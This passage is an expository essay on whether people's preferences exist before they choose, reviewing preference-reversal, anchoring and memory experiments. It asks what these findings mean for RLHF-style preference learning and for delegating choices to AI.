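# Constructed preferences: whether people's wants exist before they choose, and what delegating choices to AI would do to them

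## What it means to say that preferences are constructed

A constructed preference is one that a person works out from whatever considerations come to mind at the moment of choosing or answering. Psychologists developed the idea in the late twentieth century while studying how people choose between gambles, products and public policies. It competes with an older assumption in economics that people already have a ranking of their options and consult it when they choose. The disagreement matters to anyone trying to find out what people want, including those who build AI systems that learn from people's choices or make choices for them.

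Someone buying a first pair of hiking boots has to choose between stiff soles and soft ones, and between leather that needs waxing and mesh that lets in water, without having walked a full day in any of them. If the shop assistant asks whether a stiffer sole is worth another thirty pounds, the buyer has no answer ready but will probably come up with one. *Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999) describes an expectant father in the same position with baby strollers. He can see that some are heavier than others, but a heavy one might be more stable and a light one easier to steer, so he looks at all of them. A mother who has already owned a heavy stroller knows she wants a light one and looks only at those.

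### Preferences, wants, tastes and values

A preference is a person's ranking of one option over another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) calls it a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to someone and compares one thing with another. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2024), adds that a preference in economics ought to be total, meaning that it takes into account everything the person thinks relevant, including price and looks.

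A want is simpler than a preference. It is the state of being drawn to something, so the buyer may want the red boots and still, all things considered, prefer the brown. A taste is a standing tendency to enjoy or dislike something, and a person can have one without knowing it. Values are broader and last longer. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) treats values such as security, achievement and benevolence as the most abstract of several layers, above momentary wants, practical goals and commitments tied to a person's identity. Someone who is unsure about boots can still be certain that they want to spend more time outdoors.

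Economists usually assume that a person's preferences are complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options x and y, the person prefers x, prefers y, or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that someone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. Under these and some technical conditions, a utility function can represent the ranking by giving each option a number, and the person acts as if to get the highest number available. An observer can then infer the ranking from the person's choices, a method called revealed preference. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed going further and defining preference as choice, without reference to the mind. Most economists did not follow him, and Hausman calls revealed preference theory completely untenable. One difficulty is that choices also depend on beliefs. A buyer may choose mesh boots only because he thinks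 they are waterproof.

The standard picture also requires invariance, meaning that a person's ranking must not depend on how the options are described or on the method of asking. The second requirement is called procedure invariance. Weight meets it, since a pan balance and a sliding scale put two objects in the same order, but preferences often do not. Psychologist Paul Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) reviews experiments on preference reversals, in which people choose one gamble and then put a higher price on the other.

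### The three umpires

In a 1990 article that Slovic quotes at the start of his review, Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler used an old baseball joke to set out the possible positions. One umpire says he calls pitches as he sees them. Another says he calls them as they are. The third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them."

On the first umpire's view, people have values as they have a body temperature, and they report them as well as they can, perhaps with some bias. Their answers to different questions should then scatter around a true value, and better measurement would reduce the scatter. On the second umpire's view, people know their preferences directly, as they know the multiplication table, so every sensible way of asking gets the same answer. On the third umpire's view, the value comes into being when someone asks, so there is no true value for the answers to scatter around, and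 better measurement would not help.

Tversky and Thaler thought that the experiments best fitted the view that people construct their preferences in the process of choosing. Slovic agrees, but limits the claim to choices among options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. In those cases, he says, people do not read their preferences off a "master list". He therefore argues that people who design surveys about the worth of clean air or a wetland should work as architects, helping respondents build a value they can defend, rather than as archaeologists trying to uncover one that already exists.

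Few researchers claim that all preferences are constructed. James Bettman, Mary Frances Luce and John Payne, who did much to establish the constructive view, wrote in 1998 that people have firm and stable preferences for some objects.

### What "constructed" can mean

Part of the dispute is over what "constructed" means. Warren, McGraw and Van Boven (2011), in *Values and preferences*, separate two meanings. The first is that a preference changes with the context. They think all preferences are constructed in this sense, because context influences nearly every part of judging and choosing. The second is that the person calculates the preference while choosing. Warren and colleagues say that how much a person calculates depends on their goals, mental limits and experience. The novice in the boot shop calculates a great deal, while a mountain guide replacing a worn-out pair hardly calculates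 at all.

People often combine these two claims with a stronger one, that nothing in the person determined the answer before the question was asked, so the preference had no earlier basis. The last umpire is committed to this stronger claim, but neither sensitivity to context nor calculation on the spot establishes it.

Context can change a choice by changing what the chooser believes. In *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018) point out that speakers are more likely to call a cup with water at the halfway line half empty if it used to be full, and more likely to quote a treatment's survival rate if the treatment has raised survival. A patient who likes a treatment better when it is described as having "90% survival" rather than "10% mortality" may therefore be drawing a reasonable inference about how it compares with the alternatives,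 while their wish to live stays the same. In experiments by Leong and colleagues, reviewed in the same paper, such inferences were enough to produce framing effects, and blocking them weakened the effects. This explanation works best where people lack information and look to the context for it, and it does not rule out effects from context that carries no information.

Having to work out an answer does not show that the answer was created in the process. Multiplying 17 by 24 in one's head takes effort, but the answer was always 408. Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift make a corresponding point about preferences in *The Synthesis of Preference* (2008), using the example of a child who has never eaten chocolate. The child may already be disposed to like sweet things, and this disposition becomes a preference for chocolate over broccoli once the child has tasted both. Similarly, a shopper may dislike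 wet feet before visiting a boot shop but form a preference for leather over mesh only while there.

Kivetz and colleagues also observe that some well-known context effects depend on earlier rankings. Suppose the shop adds a third pair of boots, dearer than the leather pair and no better in any respect, but not plainly worse than the mesh pair. Decoys of this kind tend to push buyers towards the option that beats them, here the leather boots. But the decoy can only work on someone who already ranks cheap above dear and dry above wet. A formula that Tversky and Itamar Simonson proposed in 1993 makes room for both elements:

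V(x, S) = v(x) + θ g(x, S)

Here V is the value of option x in menu S, v(x) is the part that does not depend on the menu, g(x, S) is the part that does, and θ is the weight of the menu's influence. Experiments that find context effects show that θ is above zero. Showing that a preference had no earlier basis is much harder, because an experimenter would have to establish that v(x) was the same for every option.

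An experiment in *The Elasticity of Preferences* gives some reason to think that v(x) often exists. As participants approached a decision, their preferences for the attributes shifted to support the option they were coming to favour. Six to eight weeks later, those preferences had returned to near their original levels. When participants chose again, their preferences shifted to support the second choice, whichever option it was.

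None of this proves that a basis always exists. Marketing researcher Itamar Simonson, in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?* (2007), argued that people have "inherent" preferences that context does not determine and that influence them most when they experience the object. Bettman, Luce and Payne, in *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), replied that theories of construction already allow for stable preferences, and that the idea of an inherent preference is unclear. Kivetz and colleagues, who side largely with Simonson, concede that researchers cannot yet easily test whether a particular choice came from a disposition or from the surroundings. For example, nobody records all the cues in a shop or measures all of a shopper's dispositions.

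The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the question more exactly, in terms of gaps in a person's ranking. Some gaps can be filled in only one way, which the person would discover through reflection or experience. Others can be filled in several ways, and it is undetermined which ranking the person will end up with. A few may be impossible to fill, as when someone cannot say whether the loss of the pyramids would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. The boot buyer may have more than one kind of gap. Wearing the boots may settle how much they mind a stiff sole, while nothing about the buyer yet determines how much good looks are worth to them.

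### Settled preferences

A settled preference stays much the same across occasions, wordings and ways of asking. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual signs of one: the person gives the same answer at different times and under equivalent wordings, the answer predicts what they choose, and it fits with their related attitudes. A walker meets the main criteria if she says in March and again in October that she prefers stiff soles, says so whether the question is about "support" or "lack of flex", and buys stiff boots with her own money.

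A non-attitude, an answer from someone who holds no opinion on the question, is the opposite extreme from a settled preference. The political scientist Philip Converse described non-attitudes in 1964, after finding that people's answers on several political issues were only weakly related to the answers they gave at another time.

A preference can be settled wherever it came from. Someone can construct a preference in a shop one afternoon and keep it for thirty years, and someone else can have a lifelong taste without ever discovering it. Tests of whether a preference is settled can also mislead. As Ghafouri and colleagues note, a person who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will answer consistently, but will be answering a different question from the one the researcher meant to ask. A changed answer can also reflect new experience, as when a walker whose boots leaked over the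 summer answers differently in October.

### How AI systems learn from choices and ratings

Preference learning means inferring what people want from their choices, ratings or words, so that a system can act on it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces much of it to revealed preference in economics. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes behaviour and looks for a reward function, a numerical score for outcomes, that would explain it. Many recommender systems rest on the similar assumption that people engage most with what they find most rewarding. To allow for mistakes, researchers commonly assume that the probability of a choice c is proportional to exp(β E[U(c)]), where E[U(c)] is its expected utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choices are random, and as β grows they approach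 perfect consistency. This is the body-temperature view in mathematical form, because it treats U as existing before the choice and behaviour as a noisy measurement of it.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the idea to language models. Human raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives every answer a score r, and then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual assumption about raters, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater picks answer A over answer B is exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]. RLHF is one of the techniques that Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls preference fine-tuning. Some of the others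 skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on the comparisons. The standard method assumes that each rater has a preference to report, but Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that this is true for many questions about values.

### The delegation argument

If people form their preferences partly by choosing, then handing the choosing to a machine might leave them with fewer preferences. The argument runs as follows:

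1. People come to have settled preferences by choosing between options and by trying what they chose.
2. People who delegate choices to an AI system do less choosing and less trying of their own.
3. So fewer of their preferences settle.
4. So a system that learns what people want from their choices and ratings has less to learn.

Kanwal and Tran defend a similar view. They hold that preferences form through action and interaction, including interaction with AI, and conclude that AI designers should consider how people's preferences develop over time. They are mainly concerned with influence on preferences, whereas the delegation argument is about preferences that never form.

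Hoeffler and Ariely provide direct but weak support for Premise 1. They had 84 students make 45 choices between pairs of annoying noises, listen to each noise they chose, and then rate all the noises. The students' later choices agreed better with their final ratings than their earlier ones did, but the later choices were also closer in time to the ratings. Before the 45 choices, some students had practised on hard choices, some on easy ones, and others had only heard or read about the noises. None of the planned comparisons between these groups showed a significant difference in the total number of contradictions. In a second experiment, 182 participants either chose between two products or only read about them. Those who chose were somewhat surer how much each attribute mattered (p = .055), but they were estimating its importance to the average student, not to themselves. Stronger evidence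 would have to come from studies of whether choosing an option makes people like it more, and from tests of the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that experience reveals tastes that were already fixed.

Studies of people who use recommenders and AI assistants are relevant to premise 2, because these people can try a product without choosing it themselves. Someone whose assistant orders the boots doesn't compare pairs, but still has to walk in them, and so learns something about that one pair.

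Step 3 depends on how much of a preference existed before the choice and on how long a preference formed while choosing lasts. If such preferences fade within weeks, a person who delegates the choice gives up little that would have lasted. They might also make up for the loss by forming a settled preference in another way, such as talking to friends who hike.

The evidence relevant to step 4 is how consistently people rate the same material twice, and how well learning methods work when the ratings differ. If people made fewer choices, a system would have fewer records to learn from, even if their preferences were as settled as before. The system could fill a gap in those records by offering a person different things and observing the responses if the person had a fixed taste, but not if the preference had never formed.

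## How people work out a preference while deciding

To work out a preference, a person has to notice some features of the options, recall what they know about them, decide how much each feature matters, and express the result in the form requested. People do not follow these steps in strict order. Someone who is starting to favour one pair of boots may go back and look harder at its good points. But psychologists have found ways to interfere with each step and so change the answers people reach.

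### Noticing and remembering

A buyer looking at thirty pairs of boots cannot attend to the price, weight, sole and lining of every pair. In *Salience*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2021) review research on what draws attention without effort by the chooser. People notice things that contrast with their surroundings, that surprise them given what they remember, or that are prominent. A £190 price tag stands out on a rack of £80 boots but not in a mountaineering shop. In Bordalo and colleagues' models, a striking feature can distract people from their goals or from other features. So two buyers who care equally about money may choose different boots because one was thinking mostly about the price and the other mostly about the soles.

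The buyer also has to remember things, such as what wet socks feel like or what a friend said about mesh. *To What Extent Memory Could Contribute to Impaired Food Valuation and Choices* describes a general model of this step. The person brings one piece of evidence to mind at a time, updates a running value after each, and chooses when the value reaches a threshold. In symbols:

D(t) = D(t − 1) + e(t)

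Here D is the balance in favour of leather over mesh, and e(t) is the amount the latest memory adds or takes away. Suppose the buyer has four relevant memories, worth +2, +1, −1 and −2, and stops when D reaches +3 or −3. The buyer takes the leather boots if the two good memories of leather come first and the mesh boots if the two bad ones do, either way without recalling the other two.

Some evidence for this model comes from studies of the hippocampus, a part of the brain people need to remember past events and imagine future ones. Fellows (2019), in *Remembering to choose the future*, discusses two experiments by Akram Bakkour and colleagues. They scanned healthy people choosing between snacks and found more activity in the hippocampus when people took longer to decide. They then gave similar choices to patients with damage to the hippocampus, who chose more slowly and erratically than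 healthy people. Both results were stronger for choices between snacks than for perceptual judgments, so the patients probably didn't have a general difficulty with deciding. *Evidence for hippocampal dependence of value-based decisions* reports that such patients also make intransitive choices, for example taking crisps over nuts, nuts over chocolate, and chocolate over crisps.

Brain damage can affect many things at once, so an experiment that changes only what healthy people remember gives clearer evidence. In *Reminders of past choices bias decisions for reward in humans*, participants chose repeatedly between options that paid out different amounts. Occasionally, the experimenters reminded them in passing of a single earlier choice. Participants were then more likely to choose the reminded option if it had paid well that time, and less likely if it had paid badly. The reminder brought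 a different memory to mind without telling them anything new about the options.

*Cognitive and neural principles of a memory bias on preferential choices* concludes from research of this kind that people do not have stable preferences that they retrieve when they choose. Memory sampling does not require so strong a conclusion. If the buyer's memories favour leather by m on average, with a variance of σ², and the buyer draws k of them at random, the average of the draws will scatter around m with a variance of σ²/k. A buyer who thinks for longer, and so draws more memories, will usually get closer to m. On this version a value exists beforehand, much as the first umpire would say, and memory is a noisy way of reading it. That view is harder to defend if the draws are not random, especially if the question influences which memories come up.

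In *Aspects of Endowment* (2007), Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed query theory, an account of how people work out what something is worth to them. According to the theory, people break a hard valuation into simpler questions, such as "Why would I keep this?" and "Why would I rather have the money?", and answer them one at a time. The task influences which question they ask first. They answer that question more fully, because recalling one set of reasons makes it harder to recall the opposing set.

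Johnson and colleagues tested the theory on the endowment effect, in which people who own a mug typically demand at least twice as much money to give it up as non-owners would need to choose cash over the mug. They asked participants to list their thoughts as they decided. Owners and non-owners recalled different things, in a different order, and the lists predicted how much they valued the mug. The researchers then told participants which reasons to list first. When owners began with reasons for taking the money and non-owners with reasons for having the mug, the endowment effect disappeared. Changing the order also produced a similar gap between people who did not own the mug. Telling participants to start with the mug's good points may have suggested that those points were important, but random forgetting does not explain why the order mattered.

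### Weighing one feature against another

Once the features are in view, the person still has to trade them off. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, argued that the rate of exchange depends on the task. For options with two features, a simple version of their model is:

V(x) = α u(x₁) + β w(x₂)

The functions u and w turn each feature into a value, and they stay the same however the researcher asks the question. The weights α and β vary with the task. In matching, people fill in a missing number to make two options equally good. The authors predicted that the more important feature, with weight α, would count for more in choice than in matching, so the ratio α/β should be higher in choice.

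One of their problems concerned two road safety programmes. Programme X would hold casualties to 500 a year at a cost of $55 million, and programme Y would hold them to 570 at a cost of $12 million. X prevents 70 more casualties and costs $43 million more, so a person should choose X only if preventing a casualty is worth more than about $614,000 to them. Of the people asked to choose, 67% took X. Other participants did a matching task, in which they saw the same problem with one number missing and filled it in to make the two programmes equally good. Someone who wrote $40 million as the cost of X valued preventing each casualty at $400,000, and should therefore reject X at $55 million. By this reasoning, only 4% of the people who did the matching task favoured X.

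Tversky and colleagues suggested that choosing encourages people to take whichever option is best on the most important feature, because this is easier than working out an exchange rate between features and easier to defend. People can't do this when matching, because they have to give a number. Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, found the same difference across more tasks. People favoured the option that was better on the main feature most often when they chose or judged how strongly they preferred one option to the other, and least often when they matched or gave a value in money. Ratings fell in between. A researcher who replaces a choice with a rating may therefore get a different ranking of the options from the same people.

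### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The best-known evidence that the form of the question matters comes from gambling. In an experiment published in 1971, a male college student looked at two bets, which the experimenter would settle by spinning a roulette wheel with 36 numbers:

- The safe bet gave a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points and a 1/36 chance of losing 100.
- The long shot gave an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600 points and a 25/36 chance of losing 150.

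On average the safe bet pays (35/36 × 400) − (1/36 × 100), or about 386 points, and the long shot pays (11/36 × 1,600) − (25/36 × 150), or about 385. The student considered the pair three times and chose the safe bet each time. The interviewer then asked him to imagine owning each bet and to name the lowest price he would sell it for. According to Lichtenstein and Slovic's transcript of the interview, he asked for 400 points for the safe bet all three times, and for 500, 650 and then 550 for the long shot.

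If his prices were right, the long shot was worth 550 points to him and the safe bet 400, so he should have chosen the long shot. The experimenter could also exploit the contradiction by selling him the long shot for 550, letting him swap it for the safe bet, which he preferred, and buying that back for 400. He would lose 150 points without playing either bet, and the experimenter could repeat the trades.

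Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, had predicted this pattern. They thought people pricing an attractive bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little. The student's prices fit this explanation. He asked for the most he could win on the safe bet, and for the long shot he came down a long way from 1,600 but stopped well above 385. When people choose between two bets, they have no such starting number and can compare odds with odds and prizes with prizes. Another participant, reminded that his chance of winning was only 7 in 36, admitted that he had thought about the odds when choosing but not when setting his price.

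The student took part in the last of three experiments. In the first, 173 male undergraduates chose between the bets in 12 pairs and, about an hour later, set a selling price for each bet, with no real money at stake. The published rates come from six of those pairs, which had no bets in common. In the second, which used 49 pairs, people named the most they would pay to play. In the third, the researchers trained 14 students individually, took them through every decision three times, and paid them their winnings, up to $8. They also used a selling procedure in which a person does best by naming exactly what the bet is worth to them. The experimenter draws a random offer, and the person sells at that offer if it is at least as high as their price and otherwise plays the bet.

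Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972) then repeated the study with gamblers in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*. They set up a game on the balcony of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, with a professional dealer, a computer and a roulette wheel. Forty-four players completed 53 games, each lasting between one and four hours. The players bought their own chips, and most played for 5 or 10 cents a chip. The biggest winner made $83.50 and the biggest loser lost $82.75. Seven of the players worked as dealers.

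The table gives the rates of both possible contradictions. The first is a percentage of the times people chose the safe bet, and the second is a percentage of the times they chose the long shot.

| Study | Stakes | Chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot but priced the safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, selling prices | Imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| Second experiment, buying prices | Imaginary | 51% | 27% |
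| Third experiment, selling prices | Real | 56% | 11% |
| Casino, selling prices | Real | 81% | 10% |

The casino game also included bets that lose money on average, and players paid too much to escape the ones with a large possible loss. This is what would happen if people start from the largest amount at stake when they set a price. It helped to rule out another explanation, that people simply like to ask for high prices, either to bargain or because they would rather play a bet than sell it. People like that should also be reluctant to pay much to get out of a bad bet. When players had chosen a bet with a small chance of a large loss over one with a likely small loss, they still priced it as the worse of the two 76% of the time. The opposite contradiction occurred in 20% of cases.

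The second experiment gave further evidence that people use different information to choose between bets than to price them. Across its 49 pairs of bets, the difference in possible losses strongly predicted which bet people chose (a correlation of .82) but did not predict which they priced higher. The ratio of the prizes predicted which bet they priced higher (.55) but not which they chose (−.03).

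Economists had reason to distrust these results, since most theories of markets assume that people have one ranking. David Grether and Charles Plott (1979) listed thirteen possible flaws, including confusion, low stakes, and the chance that participants act oddly when they know the experimenters are psychologists. They then ran experiments designed to discredit the finding as applied to economics. They let people say they were indifferent, varied the order of the tasks, and compared a group that received a flat fee with a group that played one of its decisions for real money. Among people who chose the safe bet, 56% of the flat-fee group priced the long shot higher, compared with 70% of the group with real money at stake.

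Slovic describes two studies in which other economists tried harder to eliminate preference reversals. Werner Pommerehne and colleagues raised the face value of the prizes, and Robert Reilly put the cash on the desk in front of the participant. Reilly saw somewhat fewer reversals than Grether and Plott had, but both he and Pommerehne's group still found many.

In 1990 Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman worked out where the contradiction arises. They had people choose between each bet and a fixed sum that lay between the two prices they had named. For the student above, the sum might be 475 points. If he chose 475 points over the long shot, which he had priced at 550, he had overpriced it. If he chose the long shot over 475 points, and 475 points over the safe bet, his choices alone would be circular, since he had also chosen the safe bet over the long shot. Only 10% of the reversals were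 circular. The rest came from a mismatch between prices and choices, and by far the most common mismatch was overpricing the long shot.

They traced the overpricing to compatibility, meaning that a feature counts for more when it comes in the same units as the answer. A prize in dollars is easier to translate into a price in dollars than a probability is. To test this, Slovic and colleagues replaced the cash prizes with things such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners, and reversals fell from 41% to 24%. David Schkade and Eric Johnson recorded how long people looked at each piece of information on a computer screen. People who reversed had spent a larger share of their time on the prizes when pricing than when choosing, while people who did not reverse showed little difference. This does not show that attention caused the reversals, because someone who has decided to work from the prize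 will also look at it for longer.

### The reply that reversals are measurement error

Even a person with a perfectly stable preference would seem to reverse it if the method of asking were bad enough, so a reversal does not show that the student had no preference between the bets until someone asked. The method could introduce random error, like a bathroom scale that wobbles, or a consistent bias, like a scale that always reads two kilos heavy. Each possibility supports a different defence of stable preferences, and the evidence bears on the two defences differently.

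A defence based on wobble says that people make random slips. Lichtenstein and Slovic put this into a formula. Let p be the probability that a person truly prefers the safe bet, r the chance of a slip when choosing, and s the chance of a slip when pricing. The probability of choosing the safe bet but pricing the long shot higher is then:

p(1 − r)s + (1 − p)r(1 − s)

For the opposite contradiction it is:

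pr(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − r)s

When they tried to solve for p using their results, they found no real-number solution in any of the three experiments. The nearest possible value was one half, at which the two contradictions should be equally common. In the first experiment, one made up 42.5% of all responses and the other 3.1%.

The view that people have stable preferences but make errors in expressing them fits the data much better when people play for money. In *Preference Reversals* (2010), Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Thomas Rietz reanalysed earlier experiments and found that payments which reward honest answers bring choices and prices closer together, even where the overall rate of reversals hardly changes. With such payments, a model of stable preferences plus error fitted the data as well as any model could.

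Suppose the casino players truly preferred the long shot in 86% of the pairs of good bets, never made a mistake in pricing, and chose the bet they liked less 43% of the time. Out of 484 pairs of responses, they would then have chosen the safe bet but priced the long shot higher about 180 times, and done the opposite about 30 times. The actual numbers were 185 and 25. So even a pattern of reversals this lopsided does not prove that people lacked a stable preference.

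The explanation requires an error rate close to that of tossing a coin. People who slip 43% of the time would repeat their own choice only about 51% of the time if they saw the same pair again. The casino players saw each pair once, so their results cannot test this. *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (2017) allowed for random variation in a very general way and still found a high degree of regularity within people's choices and within their valuations, which is hard to reconcile with nearly random choices. The two tasks seemed to call on very different mental processes, even though the experimenters had tried to make them alike.

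Random error is least able to explain cases where the majority preference changes between tasks. If people report their true preference more often than not, the option most of them truly prefer should win in both tasks, though by a smaller margin in the noisier one. In the road safety problem, 67% of people favored X in one task and 4% did in the other. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman found something similar with delayed payments, which involved no gambling. When people chose between $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years, 74% took the earlier payment. When asked for the smallest immediate sum they would accept in place of each, 75% put a higher value on the later one.

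Random errors can also produce a bias in one direction. Blavatskyy's *Preference reversals and probabilistic choice* shows that a simple model in which people choose with some randomness can generate systematic reversals. Pricing errors might lean one way because a bet's top prize limits how far someone can sensibly overprice it. A person pricing a bet with an average value of $3.95 and a top prize of $4 has little room to go above the average, but could overprice a bet with a top prize of $16 by much more.

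According to the heavy-scale defence, people have a stable preference and one way of asking distorts it. This fits the 1990 results well. In most reversals, people's choices were consistent with each other and only the prices were out of line, so choices could reflect the true ranking while prices exaggerate the value of the long shot. The defence could also explain the road safety and delayed payment results, if the distortion were large enough. But its defenders then have to identify which answers are distorted. Slovic warns that "overpricing" is only a name for a gap between prices and choices, and does not mean that the choices are true. Choices are also biased, towards whichever option is better on the main feature. Without a third measure that everyone accepts, it is very hard to test the claim that a true exchange rate lies behind both answers.

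The participants' later explanations do not provide that measure. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the students in their third experiment and urged them to remove the contradiction. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three gave way only when the experimenter showed how the contradiction could make them keep losing points, and two insisted that both answers reflected how they felt. One explained that he used a different model for each task and would not change either.

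Reversals therefore count heavily against the second umpire's view that people know their preferences as they know the multiplication table, but much less against the idea that people had some preferences beforehand. Everyone in these experiments presumably already liked better odds, bigger prizes and fewer road casualties, and nothing in the results suggests that those likings depended on the question. The question did affect how much of one good thing people would give up for another.

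### What practice and money do to reversals

If people have exchange rates that they find hard to identify, then practice and a reason to care should help, and some experiments have found that they do. In *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals* (2012), Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz compared purely hypothetical bets with bets that people played out, either for money or for no money. Playing out the bets, even for no money, made the data compatible with stable preferences plus noise, and money improved the fit.

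Their explanation of this result gives less support to the idea that people already had a preference. They suggest that playing gives people a way to keep score, and that the score creates a value for them to pursue. In a related experiment that illustrates this more clearly, Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz (2003) set up the payments so that participants would do best by acting as if they disliked risk, or as if they liked it. Reversals became much rarer, and in some conditions people mostly made the opposite contradiction. So people can follow a ranking fairly consistently when an experimenter gives them one, but that is weak evidence about whether they had one beforehand.

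Markets have had mixed effects on reversals. Reversals persisted when Marc Knez and Vernon Smith let people trade the bets with one another, and when Berg and colleagues, in 1985, used people's contradictions to take money from them. But Slovic reports that two later studies, by Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu in 1990 and by James Cox and Grether in 1994, got rid of reversals by combining repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People who lose money every time they contradict themselves have good reason to make their answers consistent whether or not they had a ranking to begin with, so they may have either discovered a ranking they already had or invented one during the experiment.

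People get so much correction for few decisions outside a laboratory. Most people buy a house or agree to an operation only a few times, and nobody charges them for contradicting themselves. The odds are usually vague too. *Do preference reversals generalise?* (2012) tested bets with realistic uncertainty about both the prizes and the probabilities, and found only slightly fewer reversals than with bets whose terms were completely clear.

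## Whether a preference made on the spot lasts

The delegation argument holds only if choosing has a lasting effect on a person's preferences. The experiments on preference reversals can't show whether it does, because people mostly gave both conflicting answers in a single session. Better evidence comes from experiments that influence a preference as it forms and then test whether the influence is still there later.

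### Coherent arbitrariness

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec argued that the first price a person puts on something is largely arbitrary, and that the person then keeps later prices consistent with it. Their experiments used anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just considered. They showed 55 MBA students six products, including two wines, a cordless keyboard and a box of Belgian chocolates, with an average shop price of about $70. Each student turned the last two digits of their Social Security number into a dollar price, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then named the most they would pay for it. Any of these answers could lead to a real purchase, under rules that rewarded honest prices.

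Students whose digits fell in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. Students with above-median digits offered 57% to 107% more than the others, depending on the product. Yet over 95% of the students priced the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one.

Ariely and colleagues suggest that people have a range of acceptable prices but no exact figure within it. Suppose a student would pay something between $5 and $30 for the ordinary wine and between $10 and $50 for the better one, and her digits are 25. Since $25 is within her range for the ordinary wine, she could say yes or no to buying it at that price. If she says yes, for whatever reason, then to be consistent she has to price the ordinary wine at $25 or more and the better one higher still. If she says no, she has to price the ordinary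 wine below $25.

The students might have been trying to guess the wine's market price, so the researchers ran another test with something that isn't sold. They had 132 people listen through headphones to a 30-second high-pitched scream. They asked some people whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, asked others about 50 cents, and gave the rest no figure. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept for 10, 30 and 60 seconds of the noise, three times each. If a randomly drawn payment was higher than their price, they heard the noise and received that payment.

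People who had considered 10 cents asked for 40 cents on average to listen to a noise, those who had considered 50 cents asked for 60, and those who had seen no figure asked for 44. Whichever figure they had seen, people wanted more for longer noises, with averages of 28, 49 and 66 cents for the three lengths. The groups' prices did not get closer together over nine rounds.

A later experiment in the series suggests that the first number matters most. Forty-four students heard three different noises and considered a different payment for each, either 10, 50 and then 90 cents or the reverse. By the third noise, everyone had seen the same three figures. Students who had started at 90 cents asked for 63 cents to hear that noise again, while those who had started at 10 asked for 45, even though they had just considered 90. If people had treated the figures only as information about what the noises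 were worth, the order should not have mattered.

### The Tom Sawyer experiments

In Mark Twain's novel, Tom Sawyer presents the chore of whitewashing a fence as a rare privilege, and his friends pay him for a turn. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005), in *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, tested whether people can be unsure even whether an experience is good or bad. They told 146 students at Berkeley that one of their professors would read from Walt Whitman's *Leaves of Grass* for 15 minutes. They asked half the students whether they would pay $2 to attend, and the other half whether they would attend if they were paid $2. Then they told everyone that the reading would be free. Of the students asked about paying, 35% wanted to know the time and place, compared with 8% of those asked about being paid.

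In a second experiment, students put prices on one, three and six minutes of their professor reading poetry. Those who had first considered paying offered more for longer readings, while those who had first considered being paid demanded more for them. Either group, seen alone, would have seemed to have a clear opinion of the readings.

Students could have taken the question as a hint about whether the reading would be enjoyable, since people charge for treats and pay others to do chores. So in the third experiment, the professor first read aloud for a minute to show the students what they were pricing. Both questions appeared on the same sheet, and the last digit of each student's Social Security number determined which one they answered. The gap remained, with 49% of those who had considered paying willing to attend for free, compared with 9% of those who had considered being paid. On average,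 students in both groups would have needed to be paid to attend, $1.13 in the first group and $4.46 in the second.

Because the question was assigned at random, it's hard to see what the students could have learned from it. It could still have affected which reasons they thought of, as query theory would predict, because someone deciding whether to pay for a reading has cause to think about what might be good about it. The researchers deliberately chose an experience that was neither clearly pleasant nor clearly unpleasant, and they accept that some experiences are plainly good or bad. They didn't check later whether the effect had lasted.

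### The dispute over replication

Other researchers had trouble repeating the original results. In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012), Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis ran four laboratory experiments with students at UCLA, using a computer to generate each person's random number. When people set selling prices (willingness to accept, or WTA) for six ordinary goods, the correlations between number and price ran from −0.11 to 0.21, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 for the MBA students. When people set buying prices (willingness to pay, or WTP), the correlations were close to zero. Among 108 people who priced simple lotteries, the highest correlation was 0.08. They concluded that anchoring was real but small for goods, and they found none for lotteries.

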